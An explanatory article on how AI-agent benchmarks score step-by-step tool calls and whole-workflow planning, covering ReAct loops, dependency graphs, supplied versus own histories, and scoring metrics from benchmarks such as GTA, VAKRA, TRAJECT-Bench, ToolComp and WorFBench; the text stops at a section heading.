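# Testing AI agents on step-by-step tool use and on whole-workflow planning

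## What are tool calls, ReAct loops and workflows?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools and receives the results. A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool the model calls, and returns the result to the model. The tools can be image classifiers, database queries, calculators or any other function a computer can run.

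Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the outcome. Step-by-step tool-use benchmarks mainly test whether the agent picks the right tool and gives it the correct inputs at each step, while workflow benchmarks mainly test whether it can plan a series of dependent steps, carry them out, and change the plan when something breaks. The same agent can score very differently on the two types.

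### One tool call and its result

A tool call is an agent's request to run a named function with specified arguments. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone gives an agent an aerial image and asks how much ground the small vehicles in it cover. The agent calls the function `measure` with arguments that amount to "area" and "small vehicles". In symbols, the call at step $t$ is a pair $a_t = (k_t, u_t)$, where $k_t$ is the tool and $u_t$ contains the arguments. The measurement uses a mask, which is the set of pixels that a segmentation model has already marked as vehicles.

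The observation is whatever the tool returns, in this case an area of 506.626 square metres. The tool had run without error, but the area was almost fifteen times too large because the mask included a swimming pool. After the segmentation model redrew the mask, the area was 34.170 square metres, within the accepted range of 29.40 to 35.94.

An observation can also be a piece of text, an image or an error message. (Liu and colleagues use "tool observation" more narrowly, for judgements and measurements about objects on the ground. The wider sense is the older one.)

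Toolkits vary widely in size. *ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on satellite and aerial images, gives the agent 14 tools, including `TextToBbox`, `CountGivenObject`, `ChangeDetection` and `Calculator`. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides 104. Some of these compute vegetation or water indices, which are simple combinations of the light a surface reflects at different wavelengths. Others estimate physical quantities such as land surface temperature.

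### The ReAct loop

Most questions need more than one tool call, so the harness needs a way to get from one call to the next. The standard method goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reason" and "act". At the time, researchers mostly studied the two separately, prompting models either to reason in words without access to outside facts or to act with little reasoning in between. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, makes a tool call, reads the observation, and then writes the next thought.

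In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. It has three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or suggests five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. `lookup[string]` returns the page's next sentence containing that string. `finish[answer]` ends the task.

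In its first thought, the agent plans to search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area in question, and then find that area's elevation range. Its first action is `search[Colorado orogeny]`. The first observation, a sentence from Wikipedia that defines the orogeny, completes one turn of the loop. In its next thought, the agent notes that the text doesn't mention the eastern sector, so it calls `lookup[eastern sector]` and gets back a sentence that mentions the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions with that name. In another thought, the agent chooses the one in the United States, and a more specific search gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

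Yao and colleagues wrote this trace by hand as one of six worked examples in their prompt for PaLM-540B, a Google language model. It therefore shows the behaviour they wanted rather than what the model did unaided.

At time $t$, the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains all the observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action with a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action given the context. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is an action in $\mathcal{L}$. It only adds to the context, which influences what the model does next, and it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

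In the original experiments, the thoughts made a substantial difference, at least on long tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed only the thoughts, the best success rate in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, fell from 71% to 45%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the drop was only from 27.4% to 25.7%. Yao and Cao (2022) give more direct evidence in a Google Research post also titled *ReAct*. When a person replaced a false sentence in the agent's thoughts with a hint, the agent changed course and finished the task. A characteristic fault of the loop was that the model sometimes kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. These figures come from a 2022 model, but the loop is still in use.

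Feng and colleagues, for example, run their satellite-image agent in a loop of four stages: it calls a tool, adds the call and its result to memory, thinks, and chooses the next action. They stress that the agent sees only what the tools return, never the true state of its environment, such as the raster values in hundreds of image files. When the loop stops, the output is a final answer and a trajectory, which is the record of every tool call, argument and observation.

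A basic ReAct loop appends each result to the history without checking it. Liu and colleagues write this as $h_t = h_{t-1} \oplus (a_t, R_t)$, where $R_t$ is the returned result and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop would add the 506 square metres of supposed vehicles to the history just as it would add a correct figure.

### Workflows as graphs

A trajectory lists steps in the order they happened, but it doesn't show which steps had to wait for others. A workflow is a set of dependent steps that together turn a goal and some input data into a final product, and a graph is the natural way to draw it.

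*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) uses a directed acyclic graph $G = (V, E)$. The nodes $V$ are tool calls. The edges $E$ are arrows from one call to another, showing that the second call needs the first call's output. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, since otherwise the work could never finish.

Their example is the question whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. It takes four calls:

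- $a_1$: look up Google
- $a_2$: look up Instagram
- $a_3$: go from Instagram to its parent company
- $a_4$: compare the two companies' numbers of employees

The call $a_3$ depends on $a_2$, and $a_4$ depends on both $a_1$ and $a_3$. Because $a_1$ is independent of $a_2$ and $a_3$, the agent can look up Google at any point before the comparison.

Two numbers, depth and breadth, summarise such a graph. Depth, $d$, is the number of nodes on the longest chain of dependent calls, which here is $a_2 \rightarrow a_3 \rightarrow a_4$, so $d = 3$. Breadth is the number of nodes divided by the depth, $b = |V|/d$, which here is $4/3$. A plain chain always has a breadth of 1. Depth is the minimum number of rounds the job needs, even with unlimited parallel calls. Otani and colleagues note that a deeper graph gives early errors more chance to cascade. In a broader graph, the agent has to keep more independent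 lines of work separate and then merge them, while the model writes its plan as a single sequence of text.

Workflows with the same depth and breadth can have different shapes. In an invented satellite workflow, one call masks out the clouds in a set of images, a second computes a water index from the cleaned images, a third estimates surface temperature from the same images, and a fourth combines the two maps. Like the company example, this workflow has four nodes, a depth of 3 and a breadth of $4/3$. But all the later calls depend on the first, so a bad cloud mask spoils both branches. In the company example, a mistake about Google leaves the Instagram branch intact until the final comparison.

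The graph of a task can also differ from the trajectory of a run. To answer the Colorado question, the agent needs a search, a lookup and another search, in that order. The hand-written trace has one more search because "High Plains" is ambiguous, and that extra search is part of the trajectory but not the workflow.

### Deciding one step at a time, or all at once

A plan is the set of steps in a workflow, with their order and dependencies, as the agent sets them out before running them. Agents differ in how much of a plan they commit to before they touch a tool. Otani and colleagues, who also compared the two main styles by experiment, put the difference in three formulas. Let $q$ be the user's question. A step-by-step agent follows

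$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The model chooses each action based on the question and all past actions and observations. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so two runs may differ. The ReAct loop works this way, with thoughts added.

An agent that plans up front follows

$$\mathcal{P} = (a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q).$$

It produces the whole sequence of $T$ actions from the question alone, before it has seen a single observation. The harness then runs the sequence without consulting the model again. If step $k$ fails, the harness can go back to the model for a new plan,

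$$\mathcal{P}' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k),$$

which draws on the question and on everything that has happened up to the failure.

On the company question, the step-by-step agent queries the model before each of the four tool calls, while the upfront planner queries it once. The upfront plan therefore has to include a call about Instagram's parent company before anyone has looked up which company that is. Otani and colleagues solve this with placeholders. The model may write `$i` for "the output of step $i$", and the harness fills in the value during the run.

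When $t = k + 1$ in the first formula, it conditions on the same history as the third. Otani and colleagues conclude that the styles differ in when the agent uses feedback, but hardly at all in what feedback it has. The step-by-step agent uses each observation as it arrives. The upfront planner uses observations only when something triggers a new plan, and it must then write out all the remaining steps, not just the next one.

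So a lot depends on the trigger. Otani and colleagues use the simplest one, a failed tool call. That trigger would miss the swimming pool, since the area tool reported no failure and returned a well-formed number. A step-by-step agent would at least have the number in its context before its next move. It might find 506 square metres of small vehicles suspicious, but nothing in the formula requires it to check.

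In practice the styles overlap. The first thought in the Colorado trace is already a rough plan in words, and the later switch to "High Plains (United States)" is an example of dynamic adjustment, which means changing the rest of a plan during a run because a step failed or gave an unexpected result. Unlike an upfront planner, that agent doesn't have to follow its plan. Otani and colleagues use "plan" only for a sequence of actual tool calls, so by their definition a ReAct agent plans one call ahead, even if its thoughts describe later steps. They also mention variants of the step-by-step style that issue several independent calls at once.

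### Agent design, task length and scoring

Reports of test results often fail to distinguish between how the agent works, how long the task is, and what the benchmark scores. The term "step-by-step" adds to the confusion because it can describe both how an agent decides what to do and how its work is scored.

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, Earth-Bench, is the clearest example of testing planning separately from task length. It has 248 Earth-observation questions, which take an average of 5.4 steps in the experts' solutions. Each question has an "Instruction-Following" version, which includes about 150 characters of guidance on how to solve the problem, and an "Auto-Planning" version, which leaves that guidance out. The data, the correct answer and the amount of work are the same in both, but only the Auto-Planning version tests whether the agent can break the problem down itself. An agent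 that completes a long task with the steps spelled out has shown that it can turn instructions into correct calls and keep track of the results, which is useful, but someone else did most of the planning.

The number of calls a question takes also depends on the tools available. *VAKRA*, an IBM benchmark (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), puts different sets of tools on top of ordinary databases. With nine general-purpose tools for operations such as filtering and aggregating, the test tasks take 3.89 calls on average. They take exactly one call with about 116 highly specific tools per task, because each tool does most of the computation internally. The difficulty is then in choosing the right tool from a long list rather than composing a sequence of calls.

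Scoring is a separate choice. A step-level score measures individual tool calls, for instance by comparing them with a reference trajectory, which is a sequence of calls approved by experts. An end-to-end score measures only the final product. Feng and colleagues compute both kinds of score from the same runs of a ReAct agent. Shabbir and colleagues also report both, for agents in a ReAct-style loop answering questions that name neither the tools nor the steps. Naik and colleagues use a method between the two. They rerun the agent's calls and check whether the results contain the required information, so an unusual but valid sequence of calls still passes.

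A ReAct agent can take a workflow benchmark, and an upfront planner can take a step-level one, because the harness records the tool calls of both. Some benchmarks are designed to test the whole workflow. In the one that accompanies *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026), each case covers a complete Earth-observation pipeline, and the agent must create most of its own tools. Earlier benchmarks in the field tested how agents plan and call tools in closed environments. The new benchmark changes what the agent must do, but the agent can still either plan upfront or decide step by step.

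Naik and colleagues ran every model in the same ReAct harness, on tasks that ranged from a single tool call to chains of several. They can therefore attribute differences in score to the models, but they cannot tell from these results whether any model would have done better with a different loop.

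## How do benchmarks score step-by-step tool use?

To score an agent call by call, a benchmark needs a question, a fixed list of tools, a reference trajectory and a rule for comparing the agent's calls with that trajectory. *GTA* (General Tool Agents; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern that later benchmarks, including ThinkGeo, have followed. It has 229 questions about photographs, screenshots, tables and other images, and 14 tools for jobs such as describing an image or searching the web.

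People wrote the questions. Three annotators with a computer science background then solved each one by calling the real tools, and recorded every tool, its arguments and its result as the reference trajectory. When a tool misread an image, the annotators dropped the question, because the aim was to test the model and not the tools. Most questions take two to four steps, and the longest take eight.

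### Two calls scored by hand

Take an invented question in GTA's style. A user supplies a photograph of a car park and asks what the owner earns per hour if every car pays 4 euros an hour. The reference trajectory has two calls:

- `CountGivenObject(text="car")`, which returns 12
- `Calculator(expression="12 * 4")`, which returns 48

Suppose the agent writes the first call exactly as in the reference, but writes the second as `Calculator(expression="12 + 4")`. GTA's three scores for tool calls would come out like this, if the argument score checks values:

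| | Instruction-following | Tool selection | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second call | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Instruction-following accuracy (InstAcc) is the share of steps that go through without an error. A call with a missing bracket would fail here. Tool-selection accuracy (ToolAcc) is the share of calls that use the right tool. If $k_t$ is the agent's tool at step $t$, $k^*_t$ is the reference tool and $N$ is the number of calls, then

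$$\text{ToolAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[k_t = k^*_t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tools match and 0 if they don't. Argument accuracy (ArgAcc) makes the same comparison for the arguments. A fourth score, SummAcc, tests whether the model can write the final answer once it has all the previous steps in front of it.

The zero in the table depends on what counts as a matching argument. Wang and colleagues define ArgAcc as accuracy in predicting argument *names*. By that definition, the second call would pass because `expression` is the right name. But in their discussion, they also treat wrong values and bad formatting as argument errors. Checking values as well as names can make a large difference. In VAKRA, Naik and colleagues measure the two separately. On tasks with nine general-purpose tools, GPT-5.5 got the tools and argument names right in 83.3% of cases,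 but got the tools, names and values all right in only 64.1%.

Papers also use the same label for different scores. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) reports GTA results with a "ToolAcc" that covers both tool selection and summarising. The paper reports a score of 63.4 for GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues report 70.38. It's safest to compare such scores only within one table.

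### Supplied history and the agent's own history

The agent's second call depends on what it believes happened at the first. GTA has two modes, which settle this differently. In "step-by-step" mode, the evaluator gives the model the first $n$ steps of the reference trajectory and asks for step $n+1$. No tool runs, and the model's earlier predictions have no effect on its later ones:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a^*_1, o^*_1, \ldots, a^*_{t-1}, o^*_{t-1}).$$

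The stars mark calls and results from the reference. In "end-to-end" mode, the agent runs the tools and builds on whatever they return, so the formula has no stars and matches that of an ordinary step-by-step agent.

InstAcc, ToolAcc, ArgAcc and SummAcc are all based on the supplied history. Final-answer accuracy (AnsAcc) and some further scores for choosing the right kinds of tool are based on the agent's own history. The step-by-step mode therefore tests the model on each step separately, assuming that all earlier steps went well, rather than testing an agent as it works through a task.

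Suppose the agent in the car park example counts "vehicle" instead of "car" and gets 15, because the count includes three lorries. With a supplied history, it loses a mark for the first call, but the evaluator then replaces the 15 with 12, so the agent can still get the second call right. If it continued from its own history, it would multiply 15 by 4 and give the user an answer of 60 euros.

Supplying the history keeps an early mistake from lowering the score for later calls. If an agent has wrongly counted 15 cars, multiplying 15 by 4 is sensible but doesn't match the reference, so a call-by-call comparison on the agent's own history would count one mistake twice. *AgroTools* (2026), an agriculture benchmark with the same two modes, says the step-by-step mode allows a direct comparison with the reference and reduces the effect of accumulated errors.

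This method hides several kinds of error. An early mistake can't spread, and the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own bad call, so the test can't show whether it would notice the problem and recover. The agent also can't get stuck in a loop, as the early ReAct agents sometimes did. By the third step, it has seen the first two steps of someone else's solution, which is a strong hint about the rest. The method can still reveal when an agent stops too soon. AgroTools scores whether the model picks the right type of next step, which catches an agent that answers when it should still be calling a tool.

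Scores from the two modes can also disagree. These figures come from GTA's own leaderboards of July 2024 and March 2025, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *GTA*, a page in an index of open-source software:

| Model | InstAcc | ToolAcc | ArgAcc | AnsAcc (own history) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.19 | 61.40 | 37.88 | 46.59 |
| GPT-4o | 86.42 | 70.38 | 35.19 | 41.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.31 | 40.57 | 25.49 | 44.78 |
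| QwQ-32B | 27.02 | 13.82 | 0 | 27.31 |

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a model's weakest skill limits its performance, and that for most models this skill was filling in arguments. The first two rows fit this conclusion, since GPT-4o chose tools better than GPT-4 but filled in arguments slightly worse and got fewer answers right. Across the 16 models they tested, ArgAcc correlated more closely with final answers than the other three step-level scores did.

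The 2025 rows don't fit the pattern well. DeepSeek-V3 scores lower than GPT-4o on every step-level measure but higher on answers. QwQ-32B scores zero on arguments but solves more than a quarter of the questions. It can hardly have done that without filling in some arguments correctly, so the test itself is probably part of the reason for the zero, perhaps because the model handles a history in an unfamiliar format poorly. A supplied history can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

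*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the original GTA benchmark from short tool-use tasks to open-ended workflows. The short tasks are still hard for frontier models, which scored below 50% on them as of April 2026, according to *agentic-systems* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a digest of new research.

### When more than one call is right

Comparing against a single reference trajectory also penalises harmless differences. If the agent had written `4 * 12`, a strict comparison would have marked it wrong. VAKRA avoids this by rerunning the calls, and other designers have found different solutions.

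If calls don't depend on each other, their order shouldn't matter. In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) treat the calls for such "parallel" queries, like a flight search and a hotel search for the same trip, as an unordered set. In their "sequential" queries, the output of one call fills in the arguments of the next, such as going from a city to a hotel's location and then to that hotel's details. To build these chains, they drew a graph of which tools can feed which others, then wrote templates by hand because language models struggle to propose valid chains on their own.

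The benchmark has 1,228 working tools from ten domains, including travel, finance and education. Its 5,670 queries typically need from three to more than ten tool calls each. He and colleagues removed duplicate tools so that two different tools would less often both be right.

The exact-match score counts a query as correct only if the agent names exactly the reference tools. It ignores arguments, which are scored separately. On plainly worded parallel queries, Claude-4 scored 0.846 and Gemini-2.5-pro 0.851. On chains, they scored 0.819 and 0.807. Dependence between calls therefore lowered these two models' scores by only a few points, although the weaker Claude-3.7 fell from 0.676 to 0.583.

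Most of the TRAJECT-Bench figures come from its main test, which *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes as one-shot prediction. The model gets the query and the tool descriptions and predicts all the calls at once, with no history of earlier steps, either supplied or its own. This is closer to upfront planning than to a ReAct loop. When He and colleagues put Claude-4 in a ReAct loop, its exact match on the plain parallel queries rose from 0.846 to 0.892, and to 0.933 when the harness retrieved a fresh selection of tools at every turn. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* rebuilds the benchmark along these lines for current agents, which must find each tool through a search function before calling it.

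*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement instead of a fixed comparison. A model called FireFunction-V1 wrote a plan, then worked through the task in a ReAct loop. At each step, an annotator marked the thought, the choice of tool and the arguments as correct or incorrect, counting any reasonable move towards the answer as correct. The annotator rewrote anything incorrect, and the model continued from the corrected version. This produced 485 tasks with checked answers and 1,731 labels on individual steps.

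These labels apply to the steps that FireFunction-V1 took, so they can't be used directly to grade an agent that takes different steps. Nath and colleagues used them to test whether a model can pick the better step when shown a faulty one and its human correction. They asked each model twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so guessing would give about 50%. The best of 16 models, o1-preview, scored 80.19%, and the average was 67.54%. When the models ran the tools themselves, o1-preview scored 61.83% on final answers, and the average was 46.64%.

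Across the models, scores for judging steps and for final answers had a correlation of 0.63, so differences in judging steps account for roughly 40% of the variation in final answers (0.63 squared). Mistral Large 2 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o judged steps about equally well (72.7% and 72.6%), but Mistral Large 2 got only 46.3% of the answers right, while GPT-4o got 58.7%. Recognising a better step is a different skill from producing one, so a ToolComp step score isn't comparable with GTA's ToolAcc.

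ToolComp's public scores are now old. Scale AI, the data company behind the benchmark, lists its two leaderboards under "Legacy", and neither includes a current frontier model. *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)* covers the 287 tasks with 11 tools and was last updated in July 2025. The highest score is o1's 70.14%, but twenty models share first place because, with so few tasks, the margin of error is more than five points either way. *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* covers the 198 tasks with only web search and Python, and the highest score is o3-mini's 63.45%.

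### From single calls to agentic tasks at Berkeley

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard began by testing individual function calls, though most of its score now comes from other tests. Patil, Mao and colleagues describe the scoring of individual calls in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). A program parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its parameters and their values, and checks each part against acceptable answers. The program doesn't have to run the function, so the method extends easily to thousands of functions.

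Version 4, the current one, adds web search and memory. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a software package that runs the benchmark, the overall score is

$$S = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.1L + 0.1N + 0.1H.$$

Here $A$ is the score on agentic tasks (web search and memory) and $M$ is the score on conversations with several turns. $L$ and $N$ are the scores on single-turn calls, $L$ for functions that users contributed and $N$ for functions that experts selected. $H$ measures whether the model refrains from calling a function when none of the available ones fits. A model with full marks on $L$, $N$ and $H$ and half marks on the other two would get 65 out of 100. A model with quite different category scores could get the same total, so the overall figure no longer works as a step-level score, although the separate category scores still do.

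The shift came after Patil and colleagues found that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls, while memory, decision-making in changing circumstances and reasoning over long tasks remained open problems.

### What these tests are good for

Step-level tests are easy to run, though not to build. GTA's step-by-step mode needs only a file describing the tools, while its end-to-end mode needs a server running the tools and access keys for outside search and formula-reading services. Supplied histories also make a test easy to repeat, because every model gets the same input at every step. When an agent uses live tools, a changed web page can change the score. Naik and colleagues avoid this problem by hosting all of VAKRA's tools and databases themselves.

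The greater benefit is that a step-level score can locate the fault. For each of VAKRA's sets of tools, Naik and colleagues count how many tasks survive each stage. These are the figures for GPT-5.5:

| | Right tools | and argument names | and argument values | and final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 general-purpose tools | 86.6% | 83.3% | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| 26 narrower tools | 60.7% | 60.1% | 58.8% | 51.0% |

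The final scores are almost identical, so they don't show that the model fails at different steps in the two cases. With a few general tools, it usually picks the right ones but then loses almost 20 points on the argument values. With more, narrower tools, most of the failures occur in choosing the tool, and the model makes few errors in the arguments after that. A developer might, for instance, address the first problem by rewriting the parameter descriptions and the second by rewriting the tool descriptions.

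These benchmarks can also give a common baseline across models if the harness stays the same. Naik and colleagues give three reasons for using a bare ReAct agent. First, it has no built-in planner or task decomposition, so the score should reflect the model rather than the engineering around it. Second, its explicit reasoning step makes the model explain why it chose a tool and where the arguments came from, which helps when a domain has up to 328 tools and leaves a readable record. Third, each error or empty result goes back to the model as an observation, so it can try to correct itself within the run. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) follows the first line of reasoning by testing all models on 191 long tasks with one harness and 27 shared tools.

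A uniform harness is useful for comparing models, but it isn't necessarily neutral, because some of what looks like poor tool use is unfamiliarity with the tool-call format. Scale AI points out that models learn to call tools in particular formats during training, so ToolComp lets most models use their own native format. Even so, Nath and colleagues found that Llama models sometimes called tools in the wrong format or stopped early, and they expected that forcing the output into a valid structure would raise the scores.

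### How much of the plan does the question give away?

Critics object that step-by-step benchmarks often don't test planning because the question spells out the steps, as in the guided version of Earth-Bench. This is largely true of the early API benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that ToolBench, a 2023 collection of thousands of web tools, used questions that stated the steps and the types of tool. The queries in APIBench, from the same year, took only one step, so the agent had nothing to break down into steps.

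Wang and colleagues designed GTA to avoid questions that reveal which tool to use. They excluded questions such as "please describe the image for me", which points straight to the image-description tool. But the step-by-step mode brings back some of these hints after the model's first prediction. From then on, the supplied history shows how an expert has divided up the task so far, and the model only has to predict the next step.

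TRAJECT-Bench measures how much wording matters by using two versions of each parallel query, both with the same reference calls. The simple version specifies which tools and settings the user needs, for example to sort hotels by review score. The hard version uses a phrase like "hotels with good record". Claude-4's exact match fell from 0.846 on the simple version to 0.445 on the hard one, and its final-answer accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.517. With the ReAct loop, exact match on the hard queries rose only to 0.463, and final-answer accuracy dropped further to 0.418.

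Planning doesn't explain all of that gap, since the hard wording also makes the arguments harder to infer. But Claude-4's score for arguments fell much less, from 0.839 to 0.794, so most of the difficulty seems to be in working out which calls the request needs. Testing only the simple version would not have revealed this difficulty.

In ToolComp's final-answer test, the model writes its own plan. About 85% of the tasks need at least three tool calls, and about a fifth need seven or more, so the model has to plan. Nath and colleagues also used the step labels to test planning less directly, by having models choose between a faulty plan and its human correction. Models averaged 66.2%, and guessing would again score 50%. Choosing the better of two plans is probably easier than writing one.

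VAKRA doesn't give agents the number of calls a question takes in advance. They have to work out the chain themselves, so the objection doesn't apply, but the chains are short, averaging 2.04 calls with a maximum of five. GPT-5.5 scored 70.4% on questions that need one call and 52.4% on those that need a chain.

The objection therefore holds for scores on supplied histories and for questions that spell out their steps. It is too strong for the other tests, in which the agent has to break the task down itself, though usually into a few calls with a simple structure. TRAJECT-Bench, for instance, has only sets of independent calls and straight chains. It leaves more complicated graphs to future work, so it has no workflow like the comparison of Google with Instagram's parent company, in which two separate branches have to be combined.

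## How do benchmarks score the planning of a whole workflow?

Workflow benchmarks include branches that split and later merge. Making a plan, carrying it out and adjusting it are separate abilities, and an agent can fail at any one of them.

Take an invented task. A user wants to know how much area a lake lost between 2016 and 2026. A sound workflow finds a satellite image for each year, masks out the clouds in both, computes a water index from each, and compares the two water maps. Agents could arrive at the same wrong area in different ways:

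- An agent that plans badly never intends to mask the clouds.
- An agent that carries out its plan badly lists the cloud mask as a step, then skips it.
- An agent that adjusts badly calls the masking tool, gets an error message and carries on without a mask.

The final number can't tell these agents apart, so a benchmark needs separate evidence for each ability.

### Evidence for planning, execution and adjustment

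To judge an agent's planning, evaluators need a plan written before any tool runs and a standard to compare it with. A ReAct agent doesn't write such a plan unless asked to.

Benchmarks have to compare the plan with the trajectory to judge how well the agent carries out the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model to grade the quality of the plan and the agent's adherence to it separately, so an agent can get top marks for adherence while following a poor plan. But adherence is only desirable while the plan works. Once the masking tool breaks, an agent that sticks to its original steps is failing to adjust.

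Dynamic adjustment leaves no evidence at all unless something goes wrong. The cleanest method is to plant a fault at a known step. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, do this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of simulated tools. Their recovery rate leaves out every run in which the agent never met the fault:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered}}{\text{runs in which the agent met the fault}}.$$

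Comparing two success rates gives a rougher indication. *CangLing-KnowFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often its remote-sensing agent succeeds overall and how often the agent's initial plan succeeds unchanged. If an agent succeeded on 90% of tasks overall and on 75% with its initial plan, it would have completed the other 15% only after repairing the plan.

### Plans on paper, mock tools and real software

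Benchmarks also differ in how much of the workflow runs. Evaluators can judge a plan as text or as a graph, run it on mock tools that return a prepared answer and do no computation, or run it on real software.

| | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as text or graph | Missing steps, wrong order, unsuitable tools | Whether the calls would run, or what the agent does with their results |
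| Mock tools | Also invalid arguments, missing input files, and poor responses to planted faults | Whether the final map or number is right, or how the agent handles faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Real software | Also wrong final products and unplanned faults | Which ability failed, unless the plan and trajectory are available too |

Some benchmarks use real software to make their tests realistic. Earth-Bench has working tools and real satellite data, and in *SciWorkBench* (2026) agents carry out research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. But running thousands of workflows on full-size satellite images takes a lot of computing, and a wrong result doesn't show whether the plan was at fault. Tests that need less computing are therefore still useful.

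### Matching a plan to a reference graph

WorFBench tests plans on paper. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, drew its 2,146 test tasks from existing datasets in four scenarios:

- function calling, such as getting a week's rain forecast for Seattle
- problem-solving, which covers mathematics, common sense and questions about images
- embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment such as a simulated household or a web shop
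- open-grounded tasks, which are everyday how-to questions from WikiHow, such as how to pack a bag for a long flight

The model receives a task and a list of possible actions. It writes the steps first as an ordered chain and then as a graph whose arrows show which steps depend on others. GPT-4 wrote much of the reference material from known solutions. Qiao and colleagues discarded tasks whose steps or arrows failed automatic checks, then inspected the test set by hand.

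In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether two email addresses are disposable, and also wants the MX record for each, which names the server that receives its mail. The reference has four steps:

1. Check whether the first address is disposable.
2. Check whether the second address is disposable.
3. Get the MX record for the first address.
4. Get the MX record for the second address.

Its arrows run from step 1 to step 3 and from step 2 to step 4, so the two addresses form separate branches.

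Scoring starts by pairing the model's steps with the reference steps. A program measures how similar two steps are in meaning, ignores pairs with a similarity below 0.6, and finds the best one-to-one matching among the rest. For the chain score, it lists up to 20 valid orderings of the reference graph and finds the longest series of matched steps that appears in the same order in one of them. If that series has $l$ steps, the model's plan has $|V_p|$ steps and the reference has $|V_g|$, the score simplifies to

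$$f_{\text{chain}} = \frac{2l}{|V_p| + |V_g|}.$$

The graph score replaces $l$ with $k$, the size of the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows among them in both graphs:

$$f_{\text{graph}} = \frac{2k}{|V_p| + |V_g|}.$$

Suppose a model lists the four email steps correctly but joins them in a single line, $1 \rightarrow 2 \rightarrow 3 \rightarrow 4$. This is a valid ordering, so $l = 4$ and the chain score is 1. Steps 1 and 4 are the only pair that the model's graph and the correct graph treat the same way, since neither links them directly, so $k = 2$ and the graph score is 0.5, ignoring the start and end markers.

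Yet the plan would work. It would take longer, because steps that could run at the same time would run one after another. A model that ran all four steps at once would also score 0.5, even though getting an MX record doesn't seem to require knowing whether the address is disposable. The graph score measures how closely a plan matches the reference, which isn't quite the same as how good the plan is.

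GPT-4 averaged 67.32 on chains and 52.47 on graphs, and every other model also did worse on graphs. The gap ranged from 14.17 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20.05 for GLM-4-9B. Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning a graph is harder than planning a chain. That is probably true, but the graph measure is also stricter, so part of the gap comes from workable plans that lose points because their structure differs from the reference plan. A good graph can also save time. When Qiao and colleagues ran independent steps in parallel, the average time per task fell by 18% to 35%.

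The models date from 2024, so the scores are little guide to how current agents perform. Two small models fine-tuned on WorFBench's training set scored about 70 on graphs, far above GPT-4, but on an unfamiliar set of database tasks they scored 48.72 and 50.97, below GPT-4's 54.36. Much of what they learned seems to be how WorFBench's reference workflows divide up a task.

A plan on paper is still worth testing if better plans lead to better runs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, checked this directly. They had a model write a plan, gave it a critique from Gemini 3 Pro, let it revise the plan once, and ran both versions. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of agents in conversation with users, the results were:

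| Model | Correct plans, before → after | Average reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Better plans helped, but roughly doubling the share of correct plans raised the reward by only 0.03 to 0.07. Some of the improvement in the plans may be superficial, since the critique used the same error categories as the plan score. Even so, much of the outcome seems to depend on what happens after the plan is written.

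### Satellite workflows with imagined results

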